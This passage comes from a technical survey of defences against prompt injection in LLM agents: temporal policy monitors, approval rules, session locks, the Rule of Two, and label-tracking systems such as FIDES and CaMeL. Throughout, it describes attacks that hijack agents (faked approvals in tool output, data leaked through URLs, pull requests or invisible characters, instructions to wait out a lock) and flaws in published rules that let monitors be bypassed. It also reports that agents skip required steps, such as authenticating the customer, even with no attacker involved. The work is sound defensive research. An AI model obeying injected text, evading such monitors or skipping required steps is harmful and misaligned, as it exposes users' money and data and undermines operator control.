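*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids both problems by writing a reservation into the history before the tool runs. The reservation uses up a single-use permission, whether or not the payment later succeeds. If the outcome remains unknown, the reservation stays in place and the monitor does not retry the payment automatically. This prevents a double payment, but somebody may have to check whether the payment went through.

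### Human approval as the unlocking event

When a person's approval unlocks an action, the agent should not be able to produce that approval alone. In AgentCore, the agent still has to call the tool that requests approval, because the gateway would record a manager's own call in a separate history. The unlock rule therefore has to check the tool's output, which contains the manager's answer.

The rule must also tie the approval to the exact payee and amount. Suppose the user approves a refund of $40 to Dana. A rule that requires only some recent approval would now let the agent send $4,000 to a stranger. A hijacked agent could exploit this deliberately by asking for something harmless and using the approval for something else. A safer condition for paying *a* to *p* is

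(no completed payment) S[1 h] approval returned (*p*, *a*, yes).

AWS's documentation covers both halves of this condition, but in separate examples, so an operator who copies only one gets a weaker rule. Its rule for share sales matches the details of the sale but uses "formerly within", so one approval to sell 100 shares lets the agent sell 100 shares repeatedly for an hour. Its single-use rule ends the permission after one transfer but doesn't check the payee or the amount.

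If the user can withdraw an approval, a "since within" condition can also require that no withdrawal has happened since the approval. Requiring two approvers is harder because AWS's counting operator counts events, not people, so one manager could satisfy the rule by approving twice.

Sankar and colleagues specify what the user approves in more detail. The program running the agent builds the confirmation request from the proposed call. It ties the user's answer to the action, its arguments, the record involved, the details shown on screen and the current state of the database. If an order changes after the customer has confirmed, the old confirmation no longer matches. The on-screen details matter because an agent that wrote its own question could display one person's name while proposing a payment to someone else.

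In one example, a shop's agent is exchanging an item when it reads an injected note. The note falsely claims that the customer has approved charging the price difference to a gift card, which belongs to the attacker. An unprotected agent makes the charge. The monitor blocks it because text in a tool's output never counts as evidence of approval, and because the card isn't on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and the corrected exchange goes through once.

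Sankar and colleagues proved that their monitor applies its written rules correctly, but the proof does not cover turning ordinary conversation into a record of consent, such as deciding whether "sure, whatever's easiest" approves a particular $40 charge. In their experiments, a second language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it sometimes generated incorrect confirmations. A button showing the payee and amount avoids this problem, though people who see too many of them may stop reading them.

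An approval rule amounts to a ban if nobody is available to approve. Sankar and colleagues tested this situation on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in fields such as finance and travel. Their sessions let agents read but contained no permissions or confirmations for changing anything. Injections hidden in content the agents read succeeded in 3.8 percent of cases, down from 22.3 percent without the monitor. But the agents also completed only 12.5 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1 percent. The drop in successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well approvals would work in a system that granted them.

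### Mistakes in a published set of rules

Even specialists can miss small errors in these rules. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) sets out seven requirements for an assistant that trades shares for a private bank's clients. Four of them unlock trading after an earlier event, but the rules printed for those four do not do what the text describes.

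| Requirement | What the printed rule tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolio must be one that the client lookup returned. | whether the lookup and the trade have the same client profile as an argument | The agent can name a portfolio that the lookup never returned. |
| The agent must have a fresh market price. | whether any price lookup succeeded in the past 30 seconds | The price of one stock unlocks a trade in another. |
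| Each trade over $25,000 needs its own approval. | whether an approval call had the argument "approved", with no completed trade since | Approval of a $30,000 trade also unlocks a $500,000 trade in a different stock. |
| Trading stops after 15 minutes without contact with the human adviser. | whether the adviser has *not* been in contact for 15 minutes | The rule permits trades only while the adviser is away. |

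The approval rule also looks for "approved" in the arguments of the approval call, which the caller supplies, although the person's answer should be in the output. An agent with access to that tool could therefore write "approved" itself. The rule can be too strict as well, because a completed $500 trade needs no approval but uses up one meant for a larger trade. The fault in the last row of the table comes from using "unless" instead of "when".

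Even if these errors were corrected, the rules would not work together as intended. Each is a separate permit for trading, and Dogwood allows a call if any one permit applies. The approval rule permits every trade under $25,000, so such a trade can go ahead without a client lookup or a fresh price. The walkthrough says that a request goes ahead only if all policies permit it, which contradicts AWS's description of the language.

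An operator can make several conditions compulsory by joining them with "and" inside one permit, which may contain up to three temporal operators. The operator can also write a forbid with an exception, such as "forbid trading unless a matching price lookup has just succeeded", because a forbid overrides every permit. Sankar and colleagues instead add a third kind of rule to their language, called a requirement, which a call must satisfy even if a permit applies. This makes it harder to leave a condition optional by mistake.

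Operators may increasingly review rules that software has drafted. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* introduces a tool that turns written requirements into Dogwood policies. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, December 2026) reports on a preview service that drafts agent policies from a company's procedures and logs for staff to approve. A reviewer could easily miss a misplaced "unless" in such a draft, but working through a few sequences of calls, as in the refund table, would expose it.

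### Order rules for agents that nobody is attacking

Developers also use unlock rules to keep an agent working as intended. AWS recommends them to make agents follow a company's standard procedures and to catch an agent that looks up one account number and then makes up another.

Sankar and colleagues give some idea of how often agents skip steps when no attacker is involved. They ran five small Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls over two runs of each task. Of these, 411 broke a rule about earlier events, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the record it was about to use. An overlapping group of 338 calls would have changed something without the customer's confirmation.

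These counts overstate the danger. In 164 of the 411 cases, no rule stopped the call except two that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. When the same agents ran without a monitor, they made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. Stronger models would probably also skip fewer steps. When the monitor gave no reasons for its refusals, it blocked 426 calls by the smallest model and 107 by the largest. When it gave reasons, the agents completed 70.9 percent of tasks, compared with 72.7 percent without a monitor, a difference that could be due to chance.

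Longer procedures need a chain of rules. In AWS's banking example, the agent must retrieve a client's profile, then load the portfolio, and only then rebalance it. One permit unlocks the second step after the first, and another unlocks the third after the second. Each permit requires the preceding step to have happened within the last five minutes, so the profile may be almost ten minutes old by the time the agent rebalances the portfolio. Neither permit compares the client or portfolio between steps, so an agent could retrieve one client's profile and rebalance another's portfolio. These rules may be enough for a company that mainly wants its agent to remember each step, but they would not protect clients from a hijacked agent.

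An *AGENTSPEC* (2025) rule can start a missing step itself, whereas after a refusal under a Dogwood rule, the agent has to work out what is missing and do it. Each *AGENTSPEC* rule has a trigger, such as a financial transaction; a condition, such as an amount above a threshold; and an action for the monitor to take, such as asking the user to confirm. A rule can also make the language model re-examine its plan before a risky task. This may catch a mistake, but an injection that has taken over the model could also control the outcome of that review.

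## Rules that lock actions after a call

Unlock rules and lock rules fail in different ways when the history is incomplete. If a lookup is missing from the history, an unlock rule blocks a legitimate payment, which is inconvenient but safe. If a call that should have triggered a lock is missing, the monitor lets the dangerous action through. Anyone writing a lock rule therefore has to identify every call that should trigger it.

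Some rules lock actions after a call that brings data into the model's context, such as reading a stranger's email. Others do so after a call that uses up an allowance, such as a third payment within five minutes. An allowance can recover with time, but a stranger's text can influence the model for the rest of the session.

### Two flags and four states

The earlier lock on send_email used one bit to record whether the agent had read the inbox. A more general lock uses two flags that start at 0, *u* for "has read untrusted content" and *p* for "has read private data". To see them change separately, suppose the agent also has read_page, which fetches a web page, and read_notes, which opens notes that only the user can write.

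| Tool | Turns on *u* (untrusted content) | Turns on *p* (private data) |
|---|---|---|
| read_page | yes | no |
| read_notes | no | yes |
| read_inbox | yes | yes |
| list_transactions | yes, if it shows payers' messages | yes |

Reading the inbox turns on both flags because its contents are private and anybody can add to them. The monitor should turn on a flag when it authorizes a read, without waiting for the result. If it waited, the agent could send an email before the lock took effect.

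A strict rule blocks every consequential action, meaning any that could do harm, such as moving money, deleting data or sending a message, once *u* = 1. A looser rule blocks only outbound actions, which could carry information to an outsider, and only once both *u* and *p* are 1.

| Untrusted content read? | Private data read? | Strict rule refuses | Looser rule refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | nothing | nothing |
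| no | yes | nothing | nothing |
| yes | no | all consequential actions | nothing |
| yes | yes | all consequential actions | outbound actions |

The looser rule assumes that stealing data requires both an attacker's instructions and something to steal. An agent that has read only the user's notes has no attacker's instructions to follow, and one that has read only web pages has no private data to leak unless the user's request contained a secret. In that case, *p* should start at 1.

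Both rules make some ordinary tasks impossible. The next table assumes that the assistant can also delete emails and fill in web forms.

| Task | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the inbox for the user | possible | possible |
| Find an address in the notes and email it to the user's sister | possible | possible |
| Read a company's web page and fill in its contact form | impossible | possible |
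| Read the inbox and delete the junk | impossible | possible |
| Answer an email using information from other emails | impossible | impossible |
| Refund last week's payer, if the bank shows payers' messages | impossible | impossible |

The looser rule blocks the refund because a payment can carry information, for example in its amount. The lock applies even if an unlock rule has already limited the payment to someone who paid the user last week.

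Web research is also awkward because a web request sends data out. A hijacked agent can leak a secret to an attacker's server by putting it in the address it requests. If the agent reads the user's notes and then opens a web page, the looser rule allows that page because *u* is still 0. Opening the page sets *u* to 1, so the monitor has to refuse the next one. If the strict rule counts web requests as consequential, it stops the agent after one page even when the agent has read nothing private.

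The looser rule also fails to stop some attacks. An agent hijacked by a web page can pay the attacker while *p* is 0, because the rule covers only private data. A hijacked agent can also delete the bank's fraud warning after reading the inbox, because deleting an email sends nothing out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The looser rule follows from Simon Willison's argument in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out the private data.

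A single connection can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol. An attacker could post an issue in a public code project, where the agent would read it. The agent could then read the user's private projects and expose their contents in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Companies usually fixed this kind of flaw in their own products by blocking the way data could get out. Willison says they can't do the same for users who combine tools from different suppliers, and he advises those users to avoid combining all three.

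That advice concerns which tools to install together. A lock applies the same idea to the agent's earlier calls. The agent may have all three kinds of tool, and it may send messages freely until what it has read sets both flags.

Willison also distrusted products that try to detect malicious text, saying that catching 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison summarizes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), later supported this view. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a prize competition defeated all 12. Those defences predate models such as Opus 5, but a lock doesn't rely on detecting attacks.

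Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta beyond data theft. Its name and form come from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison's note on the *Chromium Docs* (2025), code there should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

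- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Meta gives an example of an agent for each pair.

| Agent | Property it gives up | How the developer restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | acting freely | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only addresses supplied by trusted sources. |
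| Research assistant that browses and fills in forms | sensitive access | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts. |
| Internal coding agent that can change production systems | untrustworthy inputs | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it. |

An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts by browsing the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems. This switch is a lock rule triggered by that access.

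Meta's rule falls between the strict and looser rules. Once both flags are on, it blocks internal state changes, such as deleting an email, as well as outbound messages. With only *u* on, it still allows actions that the strict rule would block. Willison welcomed that Meta's rule covers state changes, because the trifecta covers only data theft.

Critics objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to act can do harm without any private data. Meta originally labeled this combination "safe" in its diagram, then changed the label to "lower risk". The definition of sensitive access partly addresses the objection, because it covers systems as well as data. An agent that can make payments from the user's bank account already has sensitive access, even if it never reads a statement. A lock based only on what the agent has read would miss this access, so *p* should start at 1 for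 any agent with a tool like send_money.

Another difficulty is that many useful assistants need all three properties. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, search the user's inbox and send replies. Meta says that such an agent should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. It concedes that this works poorly for some popular uses, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security measures, because the rule does not address problems such as spam, excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

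### Deciding on actions before reading

The strict rule is the simplest way to follow a principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025): once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The principle is narrower than a ban on all such actions, because it permits an action that the user's request triggered before the agent read anything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises companies to prevent untrusted context from independently authorizing consequential actions.

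Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that follow this principle without a session-wide lock.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Text in the results affects nothing the model does. |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading any untrusted data. | the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
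| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer. | the answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text and stores its answers in variables. The main model passes the variables to tools without seeing their contents. | the contents of the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading, and the program calls the tools. | the data that passes through the program |
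| Context minimization | The harness removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query. | the query itself |

Unlike the other designs, context minimization guards against injections in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the system removes the customer's prompt from the context before the chatbot writes its quote, the prompt can't influence the price.

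A user might ask an agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". If strangers can send calendar invitations, both the strict and looser rules block this, because reading the calendar turns on both flags. With plan then execute, the agent commits to both steps, reading the calendar and then emailing John Doe, before it sees any invitation. An injected instruction can't change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents, for instance by adding a request that John Doe approve something dangerous.

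Locking an agent's choice of tools without locking their arguments provides much less protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A lock that treats moving files as a harmless internal action would not block this either.

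How much a fixed plan limits an assistant depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to limit an email assistant little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. It limits a database assistant more, because an assistant that can't read its query results can't try another query when they fail to answer the question. The researchers reached these judgements by reasoning through ten case studies and did not measure attack or task success rates.

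### Why the flags stay on

A monitor can never safely turn a flag off. Deleting a malicious email from the inbox leaves its text in the model's context. Even if the harness removes the text from the context, the model may already have copied the email's instruction into a plan or summary. The monitor checks calls, but it can't determine which of them the text has influenced.

Archestra's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial agent-security product still in beta, describes a working lock of this kind. Each session has a label that "starts open and only gets stricter". The label records a trust level, which falls when the agent reads a web page or an outsider's comment, and an audience, the people who may see data from the session. Reading an internal document limits the audience to the organization, so the agent can no longer publish a blog post but may still be able to message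 a colleague. Tracking the audience therefore blocks fewer actions than a single private-data flag, which doesn't distinguish colleagues from strangers.

Archestra's policies can assign labels by fixed rules, but in the starting policy, a language model labels the results of any tool that no rule covers. If the model mislabels a result, an action that should be locked could stay available, so operators should write rules for sensitive tools.

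Since the flags never turn off, long sessions tend to end up locked. Suppose each call independently has a 5 percent chance of bringing in untrusted content. The chance that *u* is still 0 after *n* calls is

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

This is about 36 percent after 20 calls and 8 percent after 50. Real calls are not independent, and an assistant that starts by reading the inbox turns on both flags immediately. Even so, the calculation shows why the strict rule suits short, narrow tasks better than an assistant that runs all day.

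If the lock expired, the agent could resume the blocked actions, but the protection would be weaker. An attacker could get around a ten-minute lock by injecting an instruction to wait ten minutes before sending anything. In AgentCore, a lock triggered by reading should therefore use the maximum window of 24 hours, and the application should end the session before the window runs out.

### Ways to lift a lock

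Meta suggests starting a new session with a fresh context window. The flags can return to 0 because the stranger's text is gone, but this works only if nothing brings the text back. An injection can carry over in a summary the old session's agent writes for the new one, or in saved files. If a hijacked agent can write to the user's notes, read_notes no longer returns only the user's own words and should turn on *u*.

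A person can safely carry small amounts of information between sessions. For example, an agent without access to the user's accounts could compare hotels on the web, and the user could then type the chosen hotel's name into a new session that can make payments. The user may still choose a bad hotel because of a false review, but the review's text never reaches the agent that pays.

The harness can also keep the main session unlocked by having an isolated model do the reading. Suppose the user's dentist has offered an appointment, and the user wants the assistant to accept it if it is on a Tuesday. A second model with no tools reads the inbox, and the harness rejects any answer from it except "Tuesday", "another day" or "no offer". The main model sees only that answer, so *u* can stay at 0 and the assistant can send its reply. A malicious email could cause a wrong answer and lead the assistant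 to accept an appointment that doesn't exist, but it could not make the assistant send the user's bank details.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this approach to an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. If one model reads all the files, an attacker can use a malicious file to instruct it to find other documents and send them to the attacker. In their safer version, a separate, isolated model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the email, but could get a file included anyway by submitting a real invoice.

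The protection depends on how restricted the answers are. Archestra offers a version in which a second agent does the reading and must reply in JSON with a fixed set of fields and types. According to its documentation, injected instructions cannot get through in such a reply. That is convincing if each field holds a number, a date or one of a few fixed choices, but a free-text field could contain an instruction and still fit the required format.

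Many tasks need free text, however. A yes or no from the isolated model isn't enough if the user wants a reply to a long email. In the dual LLM design, the isolated model can write the reply and store it in a variable, which the main model then sends without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could still make the isolated model include any sensitive data it had access to in the reply, or write a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

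When neither approach fits, a person can approve the blocked call. In Archestra's system, an approval covers one exact call, and the session stays locked for everything else. Approving a single call is safer than turning the flags off, because the text that triggered the lock is still in the context.

A person can approve an attack without noticing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, where even a careful reader would miss it. Many people would also struggle to judge whether a computer command is safe. Reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a desktop but much harder through a voice assistant.

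Approval can also come too late to prevent a leak. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customers' records and drafts messages to people outside the company. A person approves each message, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted tool. OpenAI recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send. A monitor could limit reading by refusing read_notes when *u* = 1, so that a possibly hijacked agent doesn't get the private data. This suits tasks that begin with web research and end with a message, because the agent can still send it.

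### Limits on counts and totals

Some locks limit how much an agent can do, regardless of what it has read. They apply whether the agent is hijacked or stuck in a loop. AWS gives the example of a runaway agent that makes dozens of trades because nothing keeps track of the total.

A count limit refuses a call once too many similar calls have occurred. In AWS's example, the gateway allows up to three transfers per session in any five-minute period and refuses a fourth. Refused calls don't count toward the limit, so the agent can make another transfer once the oldest of the three is more than five minutes old.

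A total limit adds up amounts instead of counting calls. The rule in AWS's example refuses a transfer if it would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. If an agent attempts three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes, the gateway allows two and refuses the third, because it would bring the total to exactly 3,000. To allow that total, an operator has to write the rule's condition as "more than 3,000" instead of "at least 3,000".

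Both limits use a rolling window, so they restrict the rate more than the overall amount. Three transfers every five minutes still allows 36 an hour, and just under $3,000 every five minutes allows almost $36,000 an hour. A short window may therefore stop a burst without preventing a serious loss. A 24-hour window would set a firmer limit within one session, but an agent that used up its allowance in the morning couldn't make more transfers until the next day. A hijacked agent could use up the allowance deliberately to block legitimate payments. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers plan to add windows tied to the clock, which could set a limit for each calendar day.

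These limits also require more information than a flag holds. A rolling total needs the time and amount of each payment so that old payments can be removed from it. InfoQ reports that the time to evaluate a Dogwood rule can depend on the length of the event log.

The limit must also count the right calls. AWS's banking walkthrough requires that no session exceed $60,000 in trades, but the printed rule adds up a cost field in requests for market prices. An agent could reach the limit by checking prices without buying anything, while its trades would add nothing to the total. In the accompanying table, a $30,000 trade is refused after $37,000 of earlier trades, as intended, but the printed rule would not refuse it.

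### Three transfers at once

A limit on a total can also fail because of timing. InfoQ describes an example from Dogwood's developers in which an operator caps total transfers at $5,000 and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. All three reach the monitor before the bank has completed any of them. The table compares a rule that adds the proposed amount to completed transfers with one that totals all requests, including the proposed one.

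| Transfer | Completed total plus this transfer | Verdict | Requested total including this transfer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 + $2,000 = $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 + $2,000 = $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 + $2,000 = $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | refuse |

The rule based on completed transfers lets $6,000 leave the account, and the rule based on requests lets $4,000 leave. The excess here is $1,000, but if the agent sent 100 such transfers before any completed, the first rule would allow all $200,000.

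The first rule works when transfers arrive one at a time. By the third transfer, the completed total is $4,000, and the proposed $2,000 would take it over the $5,000 cap, so a tester who tries the calls in sequence would find nothing wrong. The rule has to include the proposed amount, because comparing only the completed total with the cap would allow the third transfer even in sequence.

Summing requests works only if the monitor records each request before deciding on the next. Otherwise, two decisions could use the same outdated total. AWS says an AgentCore session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time, which prevents this. That limit can slow down an agent that makes many calls in parallel, so AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible.

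Counting requests can cause false blocks. Suppose the gateway authorizes two $2,000 transfers and both fail because the bank's server is down. No money has moved, but the monitor has counted $4,000 against the session's allowance, so it blocks the next $2,000 transfer.

A rule can safely subtract a failed transfer from the total only if the gateway authorized the transfer and the bank then definitely rejected it. AgentCore's error events include calls that failed at the bank, but also calls that the policy refused, which were never in the total. If the rule subtracted both kinds, a hijacked agent could lower the total by proposing transfers that it knew the gateway would refuse, making room for real payments.

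### Cool-downs, exclusions and locks after a refusal

A cool-down requires a pause between two uses of a tool. AWS's one-minute rule checks only completed transfers, so that a proposed transfer doesn't block itself. But two transfers sent together both pass, because neither has completed when the gateway checks them. A count limit could instead refuse a transfer when the past minute contains more than one request, including the proposed one. This would let a single transfer through and block the second of two sent together. The pause would start when the agent requests the transfer, though, so a slow transfer could finish just before the next one begins.

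Mutual exclusion prevents an agent from taking two conflicting actions. AWS mentions an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. Requiring a fixed order wouldn't help, because either action is acceptable by itself. The operator needs two locks, one that forbids denial after approval and one that forbids approval after denial. AWS's general example checks for earlier requests, so requesting one action blocks the other even before the first has finished. The example matches only tool names. For insurance claims, the rule should also compare claim numbers, or approving one customer's claim would prevent the agent from denying another's.

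AWS's banking walkthrough contains a more complicated exclusion. Its written requirement forbids buying a security and then selling it at a loss in the same session. The printed rule correctly checks for an earlier purchase of the same stock, but the explanation and the table of expected results describe an agent that sells first and then tries to buy. The table also allows the second trade after seven minutes, although the rule's window is 24 hours. The rule also takes the profit or loss from the arguments of the proposed sale, so an agent that misreports a loss as a profit would avoid the lock. The monitor should instead compare the purchase price in the history with a trusted market price.

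A refusal can also trigger a lock. In another of AWS's examples, the gateway forbids transfers for three minutes after a balance lookup returns an error. This could slow down a hijacked agent that is testing which calls the policy permits. It would also block transfers by an agent that hasn't been hijacked whenever the bank's server returned an error, because the rule doesn't distinguish between a lookup that the policy refused and one that the server failed to answer.

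## Rules that follow the data instead of locking the session

A lock on send_email refuses a harmless note to the dentist because the monitor records that the agent has read the inbox, but not whether the note contains anything from it. Labels let the monitor track this. It labels each piece of data when a tool returns it, gives a matching label to anything made from that data, and checks the labels on a call's arguments before the call runs. It can then allow an email that carries no private data, even if the agent read private data earlier in the session.

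### How labels combine

The monitor has to compare labels, so they need an order. ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) begins with two scales. The confidentiality scale has public ⊑ private, and the integrity scale has trusted ⊑ untrusted, because an agent may do less with text that a stranger could have written. A full label has one value from each scale, and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ holds only if it holds on both. This means that neither "trusted, private" nor "untrusted, public" is at least as restrictive as the other.

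When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's label is the join of their labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, if the agent combines an address from the user's notes (trusted, private) with opening hours from a web page (untrusted, public), the result is untrusted and private. The flags *u* and *p* of a session lock amount to one such label for the whole session, which the monitor joins with the label of every new result.

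A confidentiality label can also list everyone who may read the data, and an integrity label can list everyone who could have written it.

| Data | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | user, Dana, Erik | user, Dana |
| Budget | user, Erik, accountant | user, accountant |
| Email quoting both | user, Erik | user, Dana, accountant |

The join keeps only the readers on both lists, but every writer on either list. The monitor can let this email go to Erik but not to Dana, who isn't allowed to see the budget.

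### Keeping data out of the model's context

Labels work well for ordinary programs, where a monitor can follow each value from one variable to the next. They are harder to track through a language model, because any word it writes could depend on any word it has read. Costa and colleagues therefore give each model output the join of the labels of everything in the context. This is safe, but it locks the session again as soon as the model has read the inbox.

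Some researchers have tried to identify which messages affected an output and regenerate it from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead keeps the restricted data away from the model. Like the dual LLM design, it hides tool results in variables, but only those whose labels would make the context's label more restrictive.

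The refund to Dana shows the benefit of this approach. Suppose list_transactions returns an account, an amount and a message for each payment. The bank generates the first two, so the operator labels them trusted, but the payer writes the message. The harness hides the message and shows the model the rest. The context stays trusted, so the monitor can allow the send_money call that both session locks refused. The amount is private, but Dana is a permitted reader because she sent it. This depends on the operator knowing which fields a stranger can write. If payers can choose the name that the bank displays, that field needs an "untrusted" label too.

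Three requests from Costa and colleagues show how far hidden variables go.

| Request | How FIDES can carry it out | What the main model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Send my latest three emails to a colleague | It passes the variable holding the emails to the messaging tool. | nothing from the emails |
| Summarize the emails and send the summary | An isolated model without tools writes the summary into a second variable. | nothing from the emails |
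| Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | The isolated model answers yes or no, and the main model reads the answer. The isolated model then puts the event's details into a variable. | one yes or no |

In the third case, a stranger's email has influenced the main model. FIDES handles this by adding the answer's type to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with a yes or no lowest, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. An operator can then accept an untrusted yes or no where untrusted free text would be too dangerous.

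Before each call, the monitor applies an integrity check, a confidentiality check, or both. The integrity check permits a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality check permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. With the confidentiality check alone, a hijacked agent could still act, but it could not send data to anyone not allowed to read it. Operators can also relax the integrity check for particular arguments. For example, they might require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow its text to come from a web search.

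Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, which included Slack messages that the policy permitted, but the researchers discounted all three after inspecting them. The checks therefore made the agents secure, while the hidden variables mainly helped FIDES finish tasks that the checks would otherwise have stopped.

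The labels in this test were unusually good. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo injection targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field labelled trusted. An operator labelling a real company's data has no such list of attacks.

### CaMeL and its program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the separation further in CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The main model in CaMeL sees the user's request but no tool results. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about a meeting. With the assistant's tools, the program might be:

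```
emails = read_inbox()
address = ask_isolated_model("What is Bob's address?", emails)
send_email(recipient=address, text="We meet tomorrow at ten.")
```

As with other plans fixed before the data is read, a hidden instruction can't add a step, but it can make the isolated model return the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's dual LLM design had this weakness. In CaMeL, every value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The address inherits its label from the emails, so the interpreter can detect that a stranger might have supplied it. The rule for send_email is a small Python function that receives the arguments and their labels. It can allow an address the user already trusts and ask the user about any other.

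This design also has a privacy benefit. Since the main model never receives tool results, a company could use a large model in the cloud to write the program and a smaller one on the user's device to read the emails.

CaMeL gives up some flexibility in exchange. Its program has to anticipate what the tools might return, while FIDES chooses its calls one at a time and can react to trusted results. Somebody also has to write and maintain a rule for each sensitive tool. This makes Willison nervous because he finds such rules hard to get right himself.

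### What the labels add to a fixed plan

An attack on CaMeL may fail because of either of its two defences, the program written in advance or the label checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tried to separate the two by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing 16 user requests with 9 injections. In 97 of the 144 pairs, a program for the user's request would not contain the calls that the attack needs. For instance, if the user asks for a summary of recent payments, the program has no send_money step for an attacker to exploit. Only the other 47 pairs therefore test the label checks.

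Garby and colleagues ran each of those 47 pairs three times. With the label checks on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished, but CaMeL completed only about half as many of the users' tasks as it did with them off. With the checks off, CaMeL still resisted all 141 attacks when it used GPT-5.2 and 138 when it used MiMo-v2.5, so the checks had few attacks left to stop. However, these were fixed attacks from a public benchmark, and a determined attacker would concentrate on the cases where the program contains a useful call.

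Writing the program before the agent reads any data doesn't protect the agent if the program lets that data determine which tools run. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's main model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's text determined which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way while the label checks were off.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, in a small programming language that tracks labels through both the model's conversation and its programs. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different bill. Randori lets the main model mark an untrusted value as trusted when the user's request requires it, as this one did. Without that exception, the agent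 would have refused to pay even the real bill. CaMeL failed on the same case in its designers' tests, and they regard it as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

Other work from 2026 extends CaMeL. CaMeL's own rules receive the current call and the labels on its arguments, so they can't easily require that another step came first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about the order of steps and checks them against the program before any tool runs. One of these rules combines a label with a required earlier step: if the isolated model supplied the name of a computer, the agent must confirm the computer before disconnecting it from the network. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers several agents working together, where an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to the next. Labels help there only if the agents pass them along with their messages.

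### Tether's labels on files

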